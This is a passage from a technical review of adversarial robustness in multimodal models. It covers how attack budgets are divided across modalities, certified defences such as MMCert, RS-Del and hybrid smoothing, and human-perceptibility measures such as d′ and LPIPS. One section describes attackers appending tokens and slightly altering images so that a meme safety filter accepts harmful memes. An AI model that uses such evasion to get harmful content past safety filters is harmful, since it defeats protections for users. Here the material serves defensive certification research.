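For modality m, with features xₘ, the full budget is λ‖xₘ‖. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, which is the l2 norm of all the numbers in a table. The attacker splits the budget, giving each modality a share wₘ. For small changes, the loss rises by about the size of each change times the norm of that modality's gradient, ∇ₘL, so the total increase is:

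ΔL ≈ λ × Σ wₘ × ‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖

The researchers use the product ‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖ as a measure of a modality's vulnerability. Their attack sets the shares in three steps:

1. Calculate the product for each modality.
2. Divide each product by the sum of all of them.
3. Apply a softmax function, which makes each share proportional to e^(wₘ/T), where wₘ is the result of the second step and T is a setting called the temperature.

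A very low temperature gives almost all of the budget to the most vulnerable modality, while a very high one splits it equally among the modalities. The tests used T = 0.5.

Suppose three modalities have products of 6, 3 and 1, and λ is 0.5. Equal shares raise the loss by about 1.67. The second step gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which the softmax evens out to 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. These final shares raise the loss by about 2.09. Giving everything to the first modality would raise it by 3.

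The softmax therefore weakens the attack, at least where the linear estimate holds. With three modalities and T at 0.5, no modality can receive more than 79% of the budget, even if the other two have no effect on the loss. The weaker attack is another reason the published scores are upper bounds on robustness.

### Equal and unequal shares compared

The researchers tested HighMMT, a fusion model that Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) describe in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*. It passes every modality through one shared encoder, combines the results in pairs and sends them to a classifier. The tests used three collections of data:

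- CMU-MOSEI has video clips of people giving opinions, and the model judges their sentiment from video, text and audio.
- UR-FUNNY has clips of TED talks, and the model uses the same three modalities to judge whether the speaker is being funny.
- AVMNIST pairs images of digits with audio.

They trained the models with four fast versions of adversarial training that use one-step attacks, each with and without VARMAT. FGSM-RS starts each attack from a random change, while FGSM-EP, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-PCO reuse information from earlier rounds of training. VARMAT adds a penalty, β × Σ‖∇ₘL‖, to the loss to reduce the model's sensitivity to changes in its features.

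The table shows the percentage of examples each model classified correctly both before and during a PGD attack with λ = 0.5. In each pair, the first number is for equal shares and the second is for shares based on vulnerability.

| Training | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.20 / 3.78 | 0.12 / 0.00 |
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 / 55.12 | 40.45 / 38.19 | 1.78 / 0.33 |
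| FGSM-RS with VARMAT | 68.49 / 64.91 | 56.43 / 53.97 | 3.08 / 0.80 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 / 58.86 | 49.43 / 47.73 | 0.35 / 0.06 |
| FGSM-EP with VARMAT | 68.58 / 65.00 | 57.18 / 54.54 | 11.08 / 8.53 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 / 58.65 | 46.50 / 44.52 | 1.22 / 0.22 |
| FGSM-MEP with VARMAT | 67.46 / 64.20 | 54.25 / 52.36 | 4.50 / 2.63 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 / 53.63 | 41.21 / 35.82 | 1.17 / 0.37 |
| FGSM-PCO with VARMAT | 65.58 / 58.15 | 59.55 / 58.03 | 5.70 / 0.84 |

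Unequal shares did at least as much harm as equal shares in every test, and VARMAT improved every score. Dividing the budget differently also changed the ranking of the ordinary training methods. On CMU-MOSEI, FGSM-PCO beat FGSM-RS by 6 points under equal shares but lost by 1.5 points under unequal ones. Their order also reversed on UR-FUNNY.

UR-FUNNY has about equal numbers of funny and unfunny clips, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% under any attack. All four ordinary training methods scored below that, and adding VARMAT brought each of them to at least that level. On AVMNIST, even the best defended model was right only 11% of the time.

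The change that a given λ allows in each modality also depends on the number of modalities. With equal shares, λ = 0.5 lets each modality change by a sixth of its norm if there are three modalities (about 16 dB below the input) and by a quarter if there are two (about 12 dB below). The larger allowance with two modalities could explain some of the difference between AVMNIST and the other collections.

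On CMU-MOSEI, moving the budget between modalities still lowered the VARMAT models' performance by 3.3 to 7.4 points. It should have had little effect if VARMAT had made the modalities equally vulnerable. The drop was smaller than under ordinary training with three of the methods, but larger with FGSM-RS.

On CMU-MOSEI, training directly on attacks with unequal shares reduced robustness under the equal-share attack to 35.54% with FGSM-RS and 17.51% with FGSM-EP, well below the results of ordinary training. The researchers argue that shifting budgets conflict with methods that reuse earlier attacks. That may explain the FGSM-EP result, but FGSM-RS does not reuse earlier attacks and its score still fell by 20 points.

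### A defence that wins in one space and loses in another

The attack's formula includes both the gradient norm and the feature norm, but the VARMAT penalty leaves out the feature norm. The researchers also tried a penalty on the full product, ‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖, and tested both versions on CMU-MOSEI with two PGD attacks. One attack changed the features with λ at 0.5, and the other changed the model's inputs with λ at 0.1. The table shows robustness in per cent.

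| Training method | Feature attack, product penalty | Feature attack, VARMAT | Input attack, product penalty | Input attack, VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83 | 68.49 | 7.15 | 9.58 |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52 | 68.58 | 29.51 | 50.03 |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31 | 67.46 | 13.74 | 39.33 |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80 | 65.58 | 2.76 | 53.67 |

The product penalty performed better with all four training methods when the attack changed features, but worse with all four when the attack changed inputs. With FGSM-PCO, it went from 7 points ahead to 51 points behind.

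The first result is unsurprising. Apart from the factor λ, the product is the estimated damage from the feature attack, so a model trained to make it small should do well against that attack. The second result shows that the model did not become robust in general. VARMAT's scores also fell under the input attack, even though that attack used a λ one-fifth as large. With FGSM-RS, VARMAT's robustness was 68.49% against the feature attack and 9.58% against the input attack.

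### Whether the features collapsed

VARMAT leaves out the feature norm because the researchers see the product penalty as what they call an optimisation trap. They argue that a model can reduce the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero, which leaves the features with less information and overfits the model to one kind of attack.

Shrinking the features alone, however, does not reduce the product. Suppose training makes every feature a tenth as large and the next layer multiplies them by ten. The predictions stay the same, but a given change to a feature now has ten times the effect, so the gradient norm rises tenfold. The table compares versions of one model that all make the same predictions.

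| Version | Feature norm | Gradient norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Features a tenth as large | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Features ten times as large | 100 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Constant offset removed | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

HighMMT could make such adjustments. Liang and colleagues describe trainable layers after its shared encoder and a step that normalises the combined features before classifying them. The steps before the encoder have no trainable parameters, so the explanation can only apply to features taken after the encoder.

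Only VARMAT's penalty responds to a change of scale. Making the features ten times as large cuts the penalty to a tenth without changing any prediction. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) describes the same problem with fixed budgets on word embeddings, where a model could make the allowed changes insignificant by learning very large embeddings. The researchers normalised the embeddings to prevent this. Under a relative budget, larger features give no protection because the attacker's limit grows with them, so VARMAT's better scores must come from something other than a change of scale.

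The input attack left the FGSM-PCO model with 2.76% accuracy, which does not fit complete collapse either. If the features had shrunk to nothing and later layers had not compensated, the model would have given the same answer to every input, and the attack could not have lowered its accuracy.

Partial collapse remains possible, since later layers may compensate imperfectly while the model trains. But two other explanations fit the results and involve no loss of information. One is the offset problem that affects bright images and distant cars. Suppose the features consist of a constant part with a norm of 8 and a varying part, at right angles to it, with a norm of 6, which gives a combined norm of 10. If the model drops the constant part and later layers add it back, the predictions and gradients stay the same, but the product falls from 3 to 1.8. At λ = 0.5, the attacker's limit falls from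 5 to 3. The model then looks more robust in feature space, even though it is no harder to attack through its inputs.

The other explanation is that the encoder became more sensitive. Both penalties apply to the layers after the features, so neither directly restrains the encoder. The encoder could learn to place positive and negative clips in two tight groups, far apart. A moderate change to the features would then not move a clip from one group to the other, but a small change to the input might. The low scores for FGSM-RS under the input attack suggest that something similar may have happened with VARMAT too.

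Measurements could distinguish these explanations. If the features have collapsed, the part of them that varies should shrink. If there is an offset, only their average should shrink. If the encoder is sensitive, small input changes should move the features unusually far.

The input attack probably did not change raw recordings either. *RePercENT* (2026) describes CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY as collections of features that other software has already extracted. *MultiBench* (2021), which supplies them, lists pitch and a marker for voiced sound among the audio features. If pitch is in hertz and nobody has rescaled the features, a pitch of 200 would dominate the norm. A budget of 10% would then be about 20, and an attacker could apply all of it to the marker, raising it from 1 to 21, a value no recording could produce. *RePercENT* acknowledges that its input attack can exceed a modality's natural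 limits.

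## Counting changed pixels, points, samples and words

A count budget limits how many elements an attacker may change, whatever the size of each change. Unlike a relative budget, it doesn't depend on what zero means in each modality. The same rule seems to fit images, lidar scans, recordings and sentences, because they are lists of pixels, points, samples and words. Converting audio from fractions to integers doesn't affect the number of changed samples. *MMCert* uses counts because they apply easily to different modalities.

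But a count still depends on what is treated as one element. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a colour pixel as one element, whether the attacker changes one of its colour values or all three. A rival method they discuss counts each colour value separately. A limit of three changes therefore lets the attacker fully change three pixels under the first convention but only one under the second.

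The choice matters even more for text. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares 10% character noise with 10% word noise. With GPT-2's tokenizer, turning the original token sequence into the noisy one took edits equal to 71% of its length for character noise and 11% for word noise. Across five tokenizers, character noise did 6 to 10 times as much damage. This is expected because if each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of being damaged, and a damaged word often splits into several tokens.

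### How a vote becomes a guarantee

MMCert is a certified defence that extends randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi's method for images, to several modalities. It has three steps:

1. From each modality i, which has nᵢ elements, keep kᵢ at random and discard the rest.
2. Run the model on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common answer.

Suppose the attacker may modify up to rᵢ elements of modality i. A subsample that contains none of the modified elements is identical to one drawn from the original input, so the model gives the same answer. The chance of drawing such a subsample is

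P = ∏ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The chances for the modalities multiply because MMCert samples each one independently.

The proof assumes the worst about all other subsamples, which make up a share 1 − P of the total. If the attacker controls the model's answer on every one of them, the leading answer's probability, p_A, can fall by at most 1 − P, and the runner-up's, p_B, can rise by at most 1 − P. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the leading answer is therefore safe if

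p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − P)

MMCert can't run the model on every possible subsample, so it estimates both probabilities from a limited number of votes. It uses a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B, and more votes bring these bounds closer to the true values.

### Eight video frames and eight audio samples

*MMCert* tests the method on RAVDESS, a collection of videos of people speaking with one of seven emotions. Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples. The defence takes 100 votes, each based on 5 frames and 1,000 audio samples. It certifies correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips when the attacker may modify 8 frames and 8 audio samples.

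At these settings, the chance of missing all the changes is 0.675 for the video and 0.904 for the audio, so P, their product, is about 0.61. The leading answer then needs a lead of 0.78. If all 100 votes agree, the bounds are about 0.915 for the leading answer and 0.085 for the runner-up, a lead of 0.83. Three dissenting votes are enough to prevent a certificate, so the model must have answered correctly on at least 98 of 100 subsamples for over 40% of the clips, which is impressive given how little of each clip it received.

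However, the budget is very uneven. Eight frames are 7.4% of the video and last about a quarter of a second, while eight samples are 0.01% of the audio and last about a third of a millisecond.

If the attacker could also change 7.4% of the audio, they could alter 5,880 samples. The chance that 1,000 randomly kept samples include none of these is less than 1 in 10³³, so no certificate would be possible. With 100 votes and 5 frames, a certificate would be possible only if MMCert kept a single audio sample, and no model could recognise an emotion from one sample.

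Using a larger element for audio would help. Suppose the defence cuts the audio into 108 blocks of 735 samples, one for each video frame, and counts all changes within a block as one. If it keeps three frames and three blocks, P is about 0.63 when the attacker changes eight of each, and 100 votes could provide a certificate. It would cover up to 5,880 changed samples if they all fell within eight blocks, but not nine changed samples in nine different blocks. The model would also receive only a tenth of a second of sound.

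The kind of change matters too. The table shows the results when the attacker may change ten frames and ten samples, along with the lead that MMCert's theorem requires in each case.

| Kind of change | Lead required | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modify elements | 0.93 | 0% |
| Add elements | 0.78 | Over 40% |
| Delete elements | 0.46 | Over 60% |

A modification removes genuine information, as a deletion does, but also adds false information. But the zero for modifications comes from having too few votes. Even 100 unanimous votes are enough to prove a lead of only 0.83, and about 240 would be needed. Once the attacker can modify 12 frames and 12 samples, P falls below 0.5 and no number of votes would help.

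### Merging the two lists

*MMCert* compares its method with ordinary randomized ablation applied to a single list of all 79,488 frames and samples. This baseline keeps 3,000 elements, a number chosen to give accuracy similar to MMCert's without an attack. With eight changes allowed in each modality, the baseline certifies none of the clips.

With 100 votes, the baseline could not have certified any clip, even with a perfect model. The chance P that the 3,000 kept elements include none of the 16 changes is about 0.54. Levine and Feizi's condition for a certificate is p_A − (1 − P) > 0.5, so the leading answer needs a probability above 0.96. But 100 unanimous votes prove only that its probability is at least 0.93. Certifying a clip would have taken about 170 unanimous votes. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 votes in their tests. Keeping 2,000 elements would have lowered the required probability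 to about 0.83, but might have reduced accuracy.

The baseline's guarantee would also have been broader, because it covers any 16 changes, including 16 changed frames, whereas MMCert's covers at most eight frames and eight samples. Merging the lists counts a changed frame the same as a changed sample, although a frame is a whole picture and a sample is one number.

If the attacker changes only frames, the same calculations let the baseline certify up to 14 changed frames with 100 votes, compared with 10 for MMCert. But MMCert did better at every tested ratio where the attacker could change more frames than samples. A certificate also requires the model to classify the subsamples correctly, and MMCert's subsamples vary less. The baseline keeps four frames on average, but about one in 60 of its subsamples contains no video.

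### Unequal budgets for colour and depth

The second test of MMCert uses KITTI Road, where a model labels each pixel of a street scene as drivable road or not. Its input is a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. MMCert again beat the baseline for every pair of limits tested.

The experiments also compared three ways of dividing 10,000 kept pixels between the two images, with one, three or nine colour pixels kept for each depth pixel. All three performed about equally well when the attacker could change equal numbers of colour and depth pixels. Keeping fewer depth pixels worked better when the attacker could change more depth pixels than colour pixels, and the advantage grew as these two limits became more unequal.

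A simple approximation explains both results. If the defence keeps only a small share of each modality, then

P ≈ e^(−Σ rᵢkᵢ/nᵢ)

If the attacker can change the same number of pixels in the colour and depth images, and the images are the same size, P depends only on the total number of pixels the defence keeps. But if the attacker changes 10 colour pixels and 40 depth pixels, P is about 0.58 when the defence keeps equal numbers of colour and depth pixels, and 0.75 when it keeps nine colour pixels for each depth pixel.

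The approximation also shows that the defender sets the exchange rate between modalities by choosing how much of each input to keep. With nine colour pixels kept for each depth pixel, changing one colour pixel reduces P as much as changing nine depth pixels. On RAVDESS, changing one frame reduces P as much as changing about 3.7 audio samples. These rates do not depend on what people notice or what attackers can do. *MMCert* recommends keeping fewer elements from the modality that is easier to attack, as long as this does not reduce accuracy without an attack.

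### Counts against fractions

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against changes to up to 8 pixels on MNIST and up to 16 on ImageNet. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and these ImageNet pictures have 50,176, so the limits are 1% and 0.03% of the image. The ImageNet classifier therefore looks twice as robust by number of pixels, while the MNIST classifier looks 32 times as robust by fraction of the image.

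Neither comparison is strong evidence about the networks, because the number of pixels kept limits how large the certificate can be. If a subsample is more likely than not to include a changed pixel, even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. With k elements kept from a large input, the largest fraction f that an attacker may change therefore satisfies (1 − f)ᵏ = 0.5, which gives f ≈ 0.69/k. The table compares this limit with Levine and Feizi's ImageNet results for correctly classified images.

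| Pixels kept | Highest possible certificate, in pixels | Median certificate, in pixels | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69 | 63 | 52.75% |
| 1,000 | 34 | 33 | 61.00% |
| 2,000 | 17 | 16 | 62.50% |

The typical certificate is just below the ceiling, so it mainly reflects how many pixels the defence keeps. A comparison of count certificates for images and audio would also depend heavily on how many elements each defence keeps. Keeping fewer elements raises the ceiling but gives the model less information.

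An l2 certificate also implies a count certificate. If grey pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing r pixels produces an l2 change of at most √r, so an l2 certificate of 4 covers any change to 16 pixels. However, *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found that certificates designed for counts were substantially better than converted ones.

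The same voting method works for point clouds. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence by Liu and colleagues that classifies random subsets of points and certifies the result against a limited number of added, deleted or replaced points. If each subset had 16 points, such a defence could certify at most 43 replaced points in a cloud of 1,024 and 423 in a cloud of 10,000. The denser scan would seem about ten times as robust by count, but the certified fraction is 4.2% in both cases.

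Such a certificate would not cover attacks that shift every point by a few centimetres, as in the LiDAR-SHIELD tests, because these attacks change far more points than any useful limit allows.

### Edits to text

Subsampling needs some adjustment for text, because inserting or deleting a word changes the length of the list. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each token independently with probability p_del, classifies what remains and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the chance that the defence deletes all of them is p_delʳ, so p_A can fall by at most 1 − p_delʳ. The same bound holds for any mix of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With a majority vote, the answer is certified if

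p_A − 1 + p_delʳ > 0.5

For example, with a deletion rate of 90% and a p_A of 0.95, the defence can certify five edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method to text classifiers with more than two classes.

The length of the text does not appear in this formula. Five edits could be a quarter of a 20-token review or 1% of a 500-token email. Huang and colleagues point out that longer texts usually remain recognisable at higher deletion rates, so they increase the rate with length. In their tests, the rate for a text of |x| tokens is

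max(p_min, 1 − k/|x|)

where p_min is a minimum rate. Above that minimum, the defence keeps k tokens on average, however long the text is. If k is 20, it deletes 80% of a 100-token text and 95% of a 400-token text. With a p_A of 0.95, it can then certify 2 replaced tokens in the shorter text and 11 in the longer one, or 2% and 2.75%. The limit is still a count, but it grows roughly in proportion to the text. Insertions and deletions need a more complicated proof, because they change the length and therefore the deletion rate.

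Across four data sets, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% compared with earlier methods, with little or no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts. With 400 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, going from five replacements to six multiplies it by about 3 million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more edits.

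*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, which certifies robustness to character edits without voting. It divides the model's lead for its answer by the most that one edit can reduce that lead. If the lead is 2.5 and one edit can reduce it by at most 1, the answer is safe from two edits.

LipsLev certified that 38.8% of news articles would stay correctly classified after any one edit. Trying every possible edit, up to 85,686 for a single article, showed that about 62% actually would. For two edits, LipsLev certified 13.9%, while 46.5% stayed correctly classified under the best attack tested. Certified articles averaged 259 characters and the others 228, perhaps because one character usually matters less in a longer text. A limit of one edit is therefore stricter for some articles than for others, even within the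 same data set.

### Combining a count with a distance

Some more recent certificates for several modalities do not rely on counts. *SAGG* (2026) gives a certified radius for fusion models when the change to every modality has the same norm. The result depends on the units of each input, which was the original problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certifying a whole multimodal language model, including how it combines its inputs and writes its answer, remains difficult.

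Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, limit changes to text by a count and changes to images by l2 distance. They tested a safety filter on memes that are harmful only when the picture and the words appear together. An attacker may add a few tokens to the end of the text and change the image slightly to make the filter accept the meme. The defence adds random noise to the image, randomly replaces some of the added tokens and runs the filter on many noisy copies.

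The proof has to cover text and image changes together, because an attacker can combine them. It gives a set of paired limits, one on the text change and one on the image change. At one noise setting, for example, the defence certified 38% of the examples with limits of three added tokens and an l2 image change of 0.5. As with other separate budgets, token counts and image distances don't have to be converted to a common unit.

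Protecting against one added token reduced the average certified image radius only from 3.99 to 3.76. Replacing tokens within the original text was much harder to defend against. The average number of certified replacements was 1.02 when the attacker could change only the text, but 0.33 in the joint test. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make a harmful prompt safe, or the reverse.

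The certificates also rely on a very low threshold. The defence classifies a meme as unsafe if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. This makes it hard for an attacker to hide a harmful meme, but a harmless one would pass only if the filter accepted nearly all of its copies. The certificates cover only decisions that a meme is unsafe, so they do not measure how often the defence misclassifies harmless memes.

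Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style subsampling on about 100 memes and could not certify any of them. When they kept half of the text tokens and half of the image patches, the filter flagged only 12% of the subsamples on average. If a meme is harmful because of one word and one part of the picture, a subsample includes both only a quarter of the time. An emotion, by contrast, is usually visible in many frames of a video, so MMCert can discard most of them.

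However, the two methods seem to have used different thresholds. An average of 12% is far above 0.0046%, so the subsampling test must have used a higher threshold, presumably 50%. The lower threshold would not have helped a typical meme, because with half of the tokens kept, a single changed token appears in half of the subsamples, which in the worst case could include all of the 12% that the filter had flagged.

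## Matching changes by whether people notice them

One way to compare changes is to treat them as equal if people notice them equally often. A count budget instead treats one changed pixel and one changed audio sample as equal, though a person might see the first and miss the second. Matching by detection rate suits attacks that must get past a person, such as an altered photograph that a moderator checks. It also avoids the problem of units, because storing audio as integers instead of fractions does not affect how often listeners notice a change.

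### Hits, false alarms and d′

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that people notice about half the time. For many senses, it is a roughly constant fraction of the starting level, except near the limits of perception. This is an argument for relative budgets, but the just-noticeable difference here describes the strength of a single light or sound, while an adversarial perturbation is a pattern across thousands of values.

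"Half the time" is also an incomplete standard, because some people report changes more readily than others. Someone who calls every recording altered will catch every attack. Signal detection theory therefore uses two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of altered inputs that people call altered, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unaltered inputs that they call altered. The detection index is

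d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured both rates. They asked 25 people to listen to single speech recordings and decide whether each was clean. The listeners judged that 64% of the recordings altered by one attack were not clean, but they said the same of 18% of the originals. This gives

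d′ = z(0.64) − z(0.18) = 0.358 + 0.915 = 1.27

At a d′ of 0, listeners flag altered and original recordings equally often. A listener who favours neither answer would be right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1 and 84% of the time at a d′ of 2. Each listener judged two recordings of each kind, so each rate is based on 50 answers. If those answers were independent, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8.

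The index d′ separates a listener's ability to detect changes from their caution in reporting them. A listener with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has the same d′, about 1, as a listener with rates of 50% and 16%, though the first catches far more attacks.

The formula for d′ depends on the task. If people hear the original and the altered version together and pick the original, d′ is √2 × z(share correct). A d′ of 1 then corresponds to 76% correct answers instead of 69%, so percentages from different kinds of test are not directly comparable.

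### One scale for sight and sound

Researchers could use d′ to set an exchange rate between images and audio in three steps:

1. Show people original images and images altered at several budgets, and find the budget at which d′ reaches 1.
2. Do the same with recordings.
3. Treat the two budgets as equal.

Suppose d′ reaches 1 at a change of 4/255 (0.0157) for images and 0.002 for audio samples. A change to the audio then counts as much as a change about eight times larger to the image. Researchers could instead report the d′ of the smallest change that fools the model. If that is 0.3 for images and 2 for audio, the model is more vulnerable on images, because an attacker can fool it with changes that few people would notice.

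Psychologists already match sights with sounds in this way. *Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources* first measured each of 20 students' thresholds for a flashing dot and for a sound, so that the two tasks would be equally hard. In *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, people judged how fast a light or a sound pulsed. The researchers added noise to the sound until people's accuracy fell to its level for the light, about 70% correct. *Examining the independent and combined effects of autistic and ADHD traits* mixed 150 sights and 150 sounds with 300 trials that contained neither, which makes it possible to count false alarms.

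These experiments used simple lights and sounds. No study appears to have measured adversarial changes to two modalities on one detection scale, so there is no measured rate to compare with the eight to one in the example.

A joint budget also needs a rule for changes to both modalities at once. If a person gets independent evidence from each sense and uses it perfectly, the combined index is

d′ = √(d′ᵥ² + d′ₐ²)

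Two changes with a d′ of 1 each would together have a d′ of 1.41. If d′ grows in proportion to the size of a change, a limit on the combined d′ has the same form as a limit on the weighted norm that divides each change by its own limit. But people may combine cues less well than this ideal, as the title of *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* indicates. If hearing a sound depends partly on visual attention, someone watching a video closely may also miss a change to its soundtrack.

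### What people notice in images

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm predicts when people notice a change. They applied each of ten kinds of change to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed a key to make a change stronger and stopped when they could just see it. Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 people but kept the results of only 42, because the others failed at least one of four attention checks.

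If people judged changes to a photograph by their p-norm, all just-noticeable changes would have the same p-norm. Changing s values by a levels each gives a p-norm of a × s^(1/p), so two changes to the same number of values should become noticeable at the same number of levels, whatever p is. But in the cat photograph, a change to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at a median of 62 levels, and a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37, a difference no p-norm can explain.

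Changing more of the picture sometimes made the change harder to see. People noticed a change to a square in the middle of the panda photograph at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. The square's edges may have made the change easier to see.

Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives to norms:

- Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's.
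- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure.
- Feature distance compares the numbers that a neural network computes from the two images, in this case in its last hidden layer.

The l3 norm came closest to matching what people notice, because its value varied least among the just-noticeable images. It weights large changes more heavily than l2 does but less heavily than l-infinity does.

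Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, reported a better result for l2, although they conclude that norms are unsuitable. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared 360 attacked images with the originals and rated the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". The table shows how closely the image rankings from several measures matched the ranking from these ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

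| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.973 |
| l2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR, a signal-to-noise measure | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| l0 | 0.915 |
| l-infinity | 0.645 |

Of the 15 specialised measures in the study, only MAD beat l2. On a second test, which measured how closely a fitted curve followed the ratings, PSNR scored 0.962 and l2 scored 0.914. When all images have the same dimensions, as they did here, PSNR is the l2 size on a logarithmic scale. It adds no information about human vision, so its advantage must come from the curve fitting.

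The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different changes. Fezza and colleagues used six standard attacks, at strengths from invisible to severe, so a fairly crude measure could order most of the images. Sen and colleagues included boxes, dots and altered eyes, and asked only about the point where a change becomes visible. The l-infinity norm, the usual budget for images, did badly in both studies.

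Tests at the usual budgets suggest that 8/255 is often visible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds one at a time and asked whether each had been altered. They detected over 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and more than half of those altered at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. Four in five of the photographs were altered, so these hit rates need to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. A hit rate of 80% gives a d′ of 2.1 if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 1.1 if it is 40%.

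The figures were lower for faces. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw an original and an altered face side by side and either picked the one they thought was altered or said the two were the same. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, about the same as guessing among three answers. The pictures, attacks and tasks all differ from those in the bird study, so the gap doesn't show that changes to faces are harder to see.

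*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) used a more careful design for images altered to target the brain's visual system. Its 50 participants saw pairs of images in which both, one or neither had been altered, which provided hit and false-alarm rates. At a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images made by attacks with no norm limit, sometimes called unrestricted attacks. People easily told these images from authentic ones, although such attacks are often advertised as invisible. Attacks that succeeded more often against a model were not harder to notice.

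### LPIPS and its weaknesses

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers want a formula that predicts their answers. One such formula, LPIPS, works as follows:

1. Run both images through a trained image classifier and record the numbers at several layers.
2. Scale the numbers at each position to a length of 1, and adjust for the size of each layer.
3. Join them into one list, φ(x), and measure the distance between the two lists, ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

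In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) compared LPIPS with human judgement. Participants saw two images for a second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the images were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different.

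This correlation does not contradict Sen and colleagues, who rejected network features, because they used a different network and only its last hidden layer. Averages over many images can also fit well even when individual images do not.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used their results to match budgets for different kinds of change, such as noise, warping and recolouring, so that people noticed each about equally often. This applies the proposed rule within a single modality. Tests with the matched budgets showed that an ordinary defence worked poorly against kinds of change it was not trained on. With the medium budgets, a model trained against l-infinity noise classified 55.7% of images correctly under such noise, but only 3.7% under l2 noise and 4.6% under warping. A model trained against changes within an LPIPS limit classified 45.0%, 37.7% and 51.3% correctly under the same three kinds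 of change, respectively.

However, LPIPS relies on a neural network, and attackers can fool that network too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used sets of one original image and two distorted copies, where everyone had agreed which copy looked more like the original. They then altered that copy by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about four levels out of 255. Among the cases where LPIPS had originally ranked the copies as people did, the alteration reversed its ranking in 78%. The corresponding figure for l2 was 24%. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes invisible by eye, without a formal test on other people.

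Their attack produces large LPIPS distances where people see little or no difference. An LPIPS budget would then be too strict and exclude some invisible attacks. The opposite error would be worse, because an obvious change could have a low LPIPS distance and fit within the budget. The viewing tests by Laidlaw and colleagues offer some reassurance against this error, since they included two attacks that search within an LPIPS limit.

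In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each value by at most 0.05 and raised the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all of their test images. They treat 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference, yet describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. But on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is almost 13 levels, well above the 8 that people usually noticed in the bird photographs. Many of the changes may therefore have been visible, as the LPIPS distances indicated.

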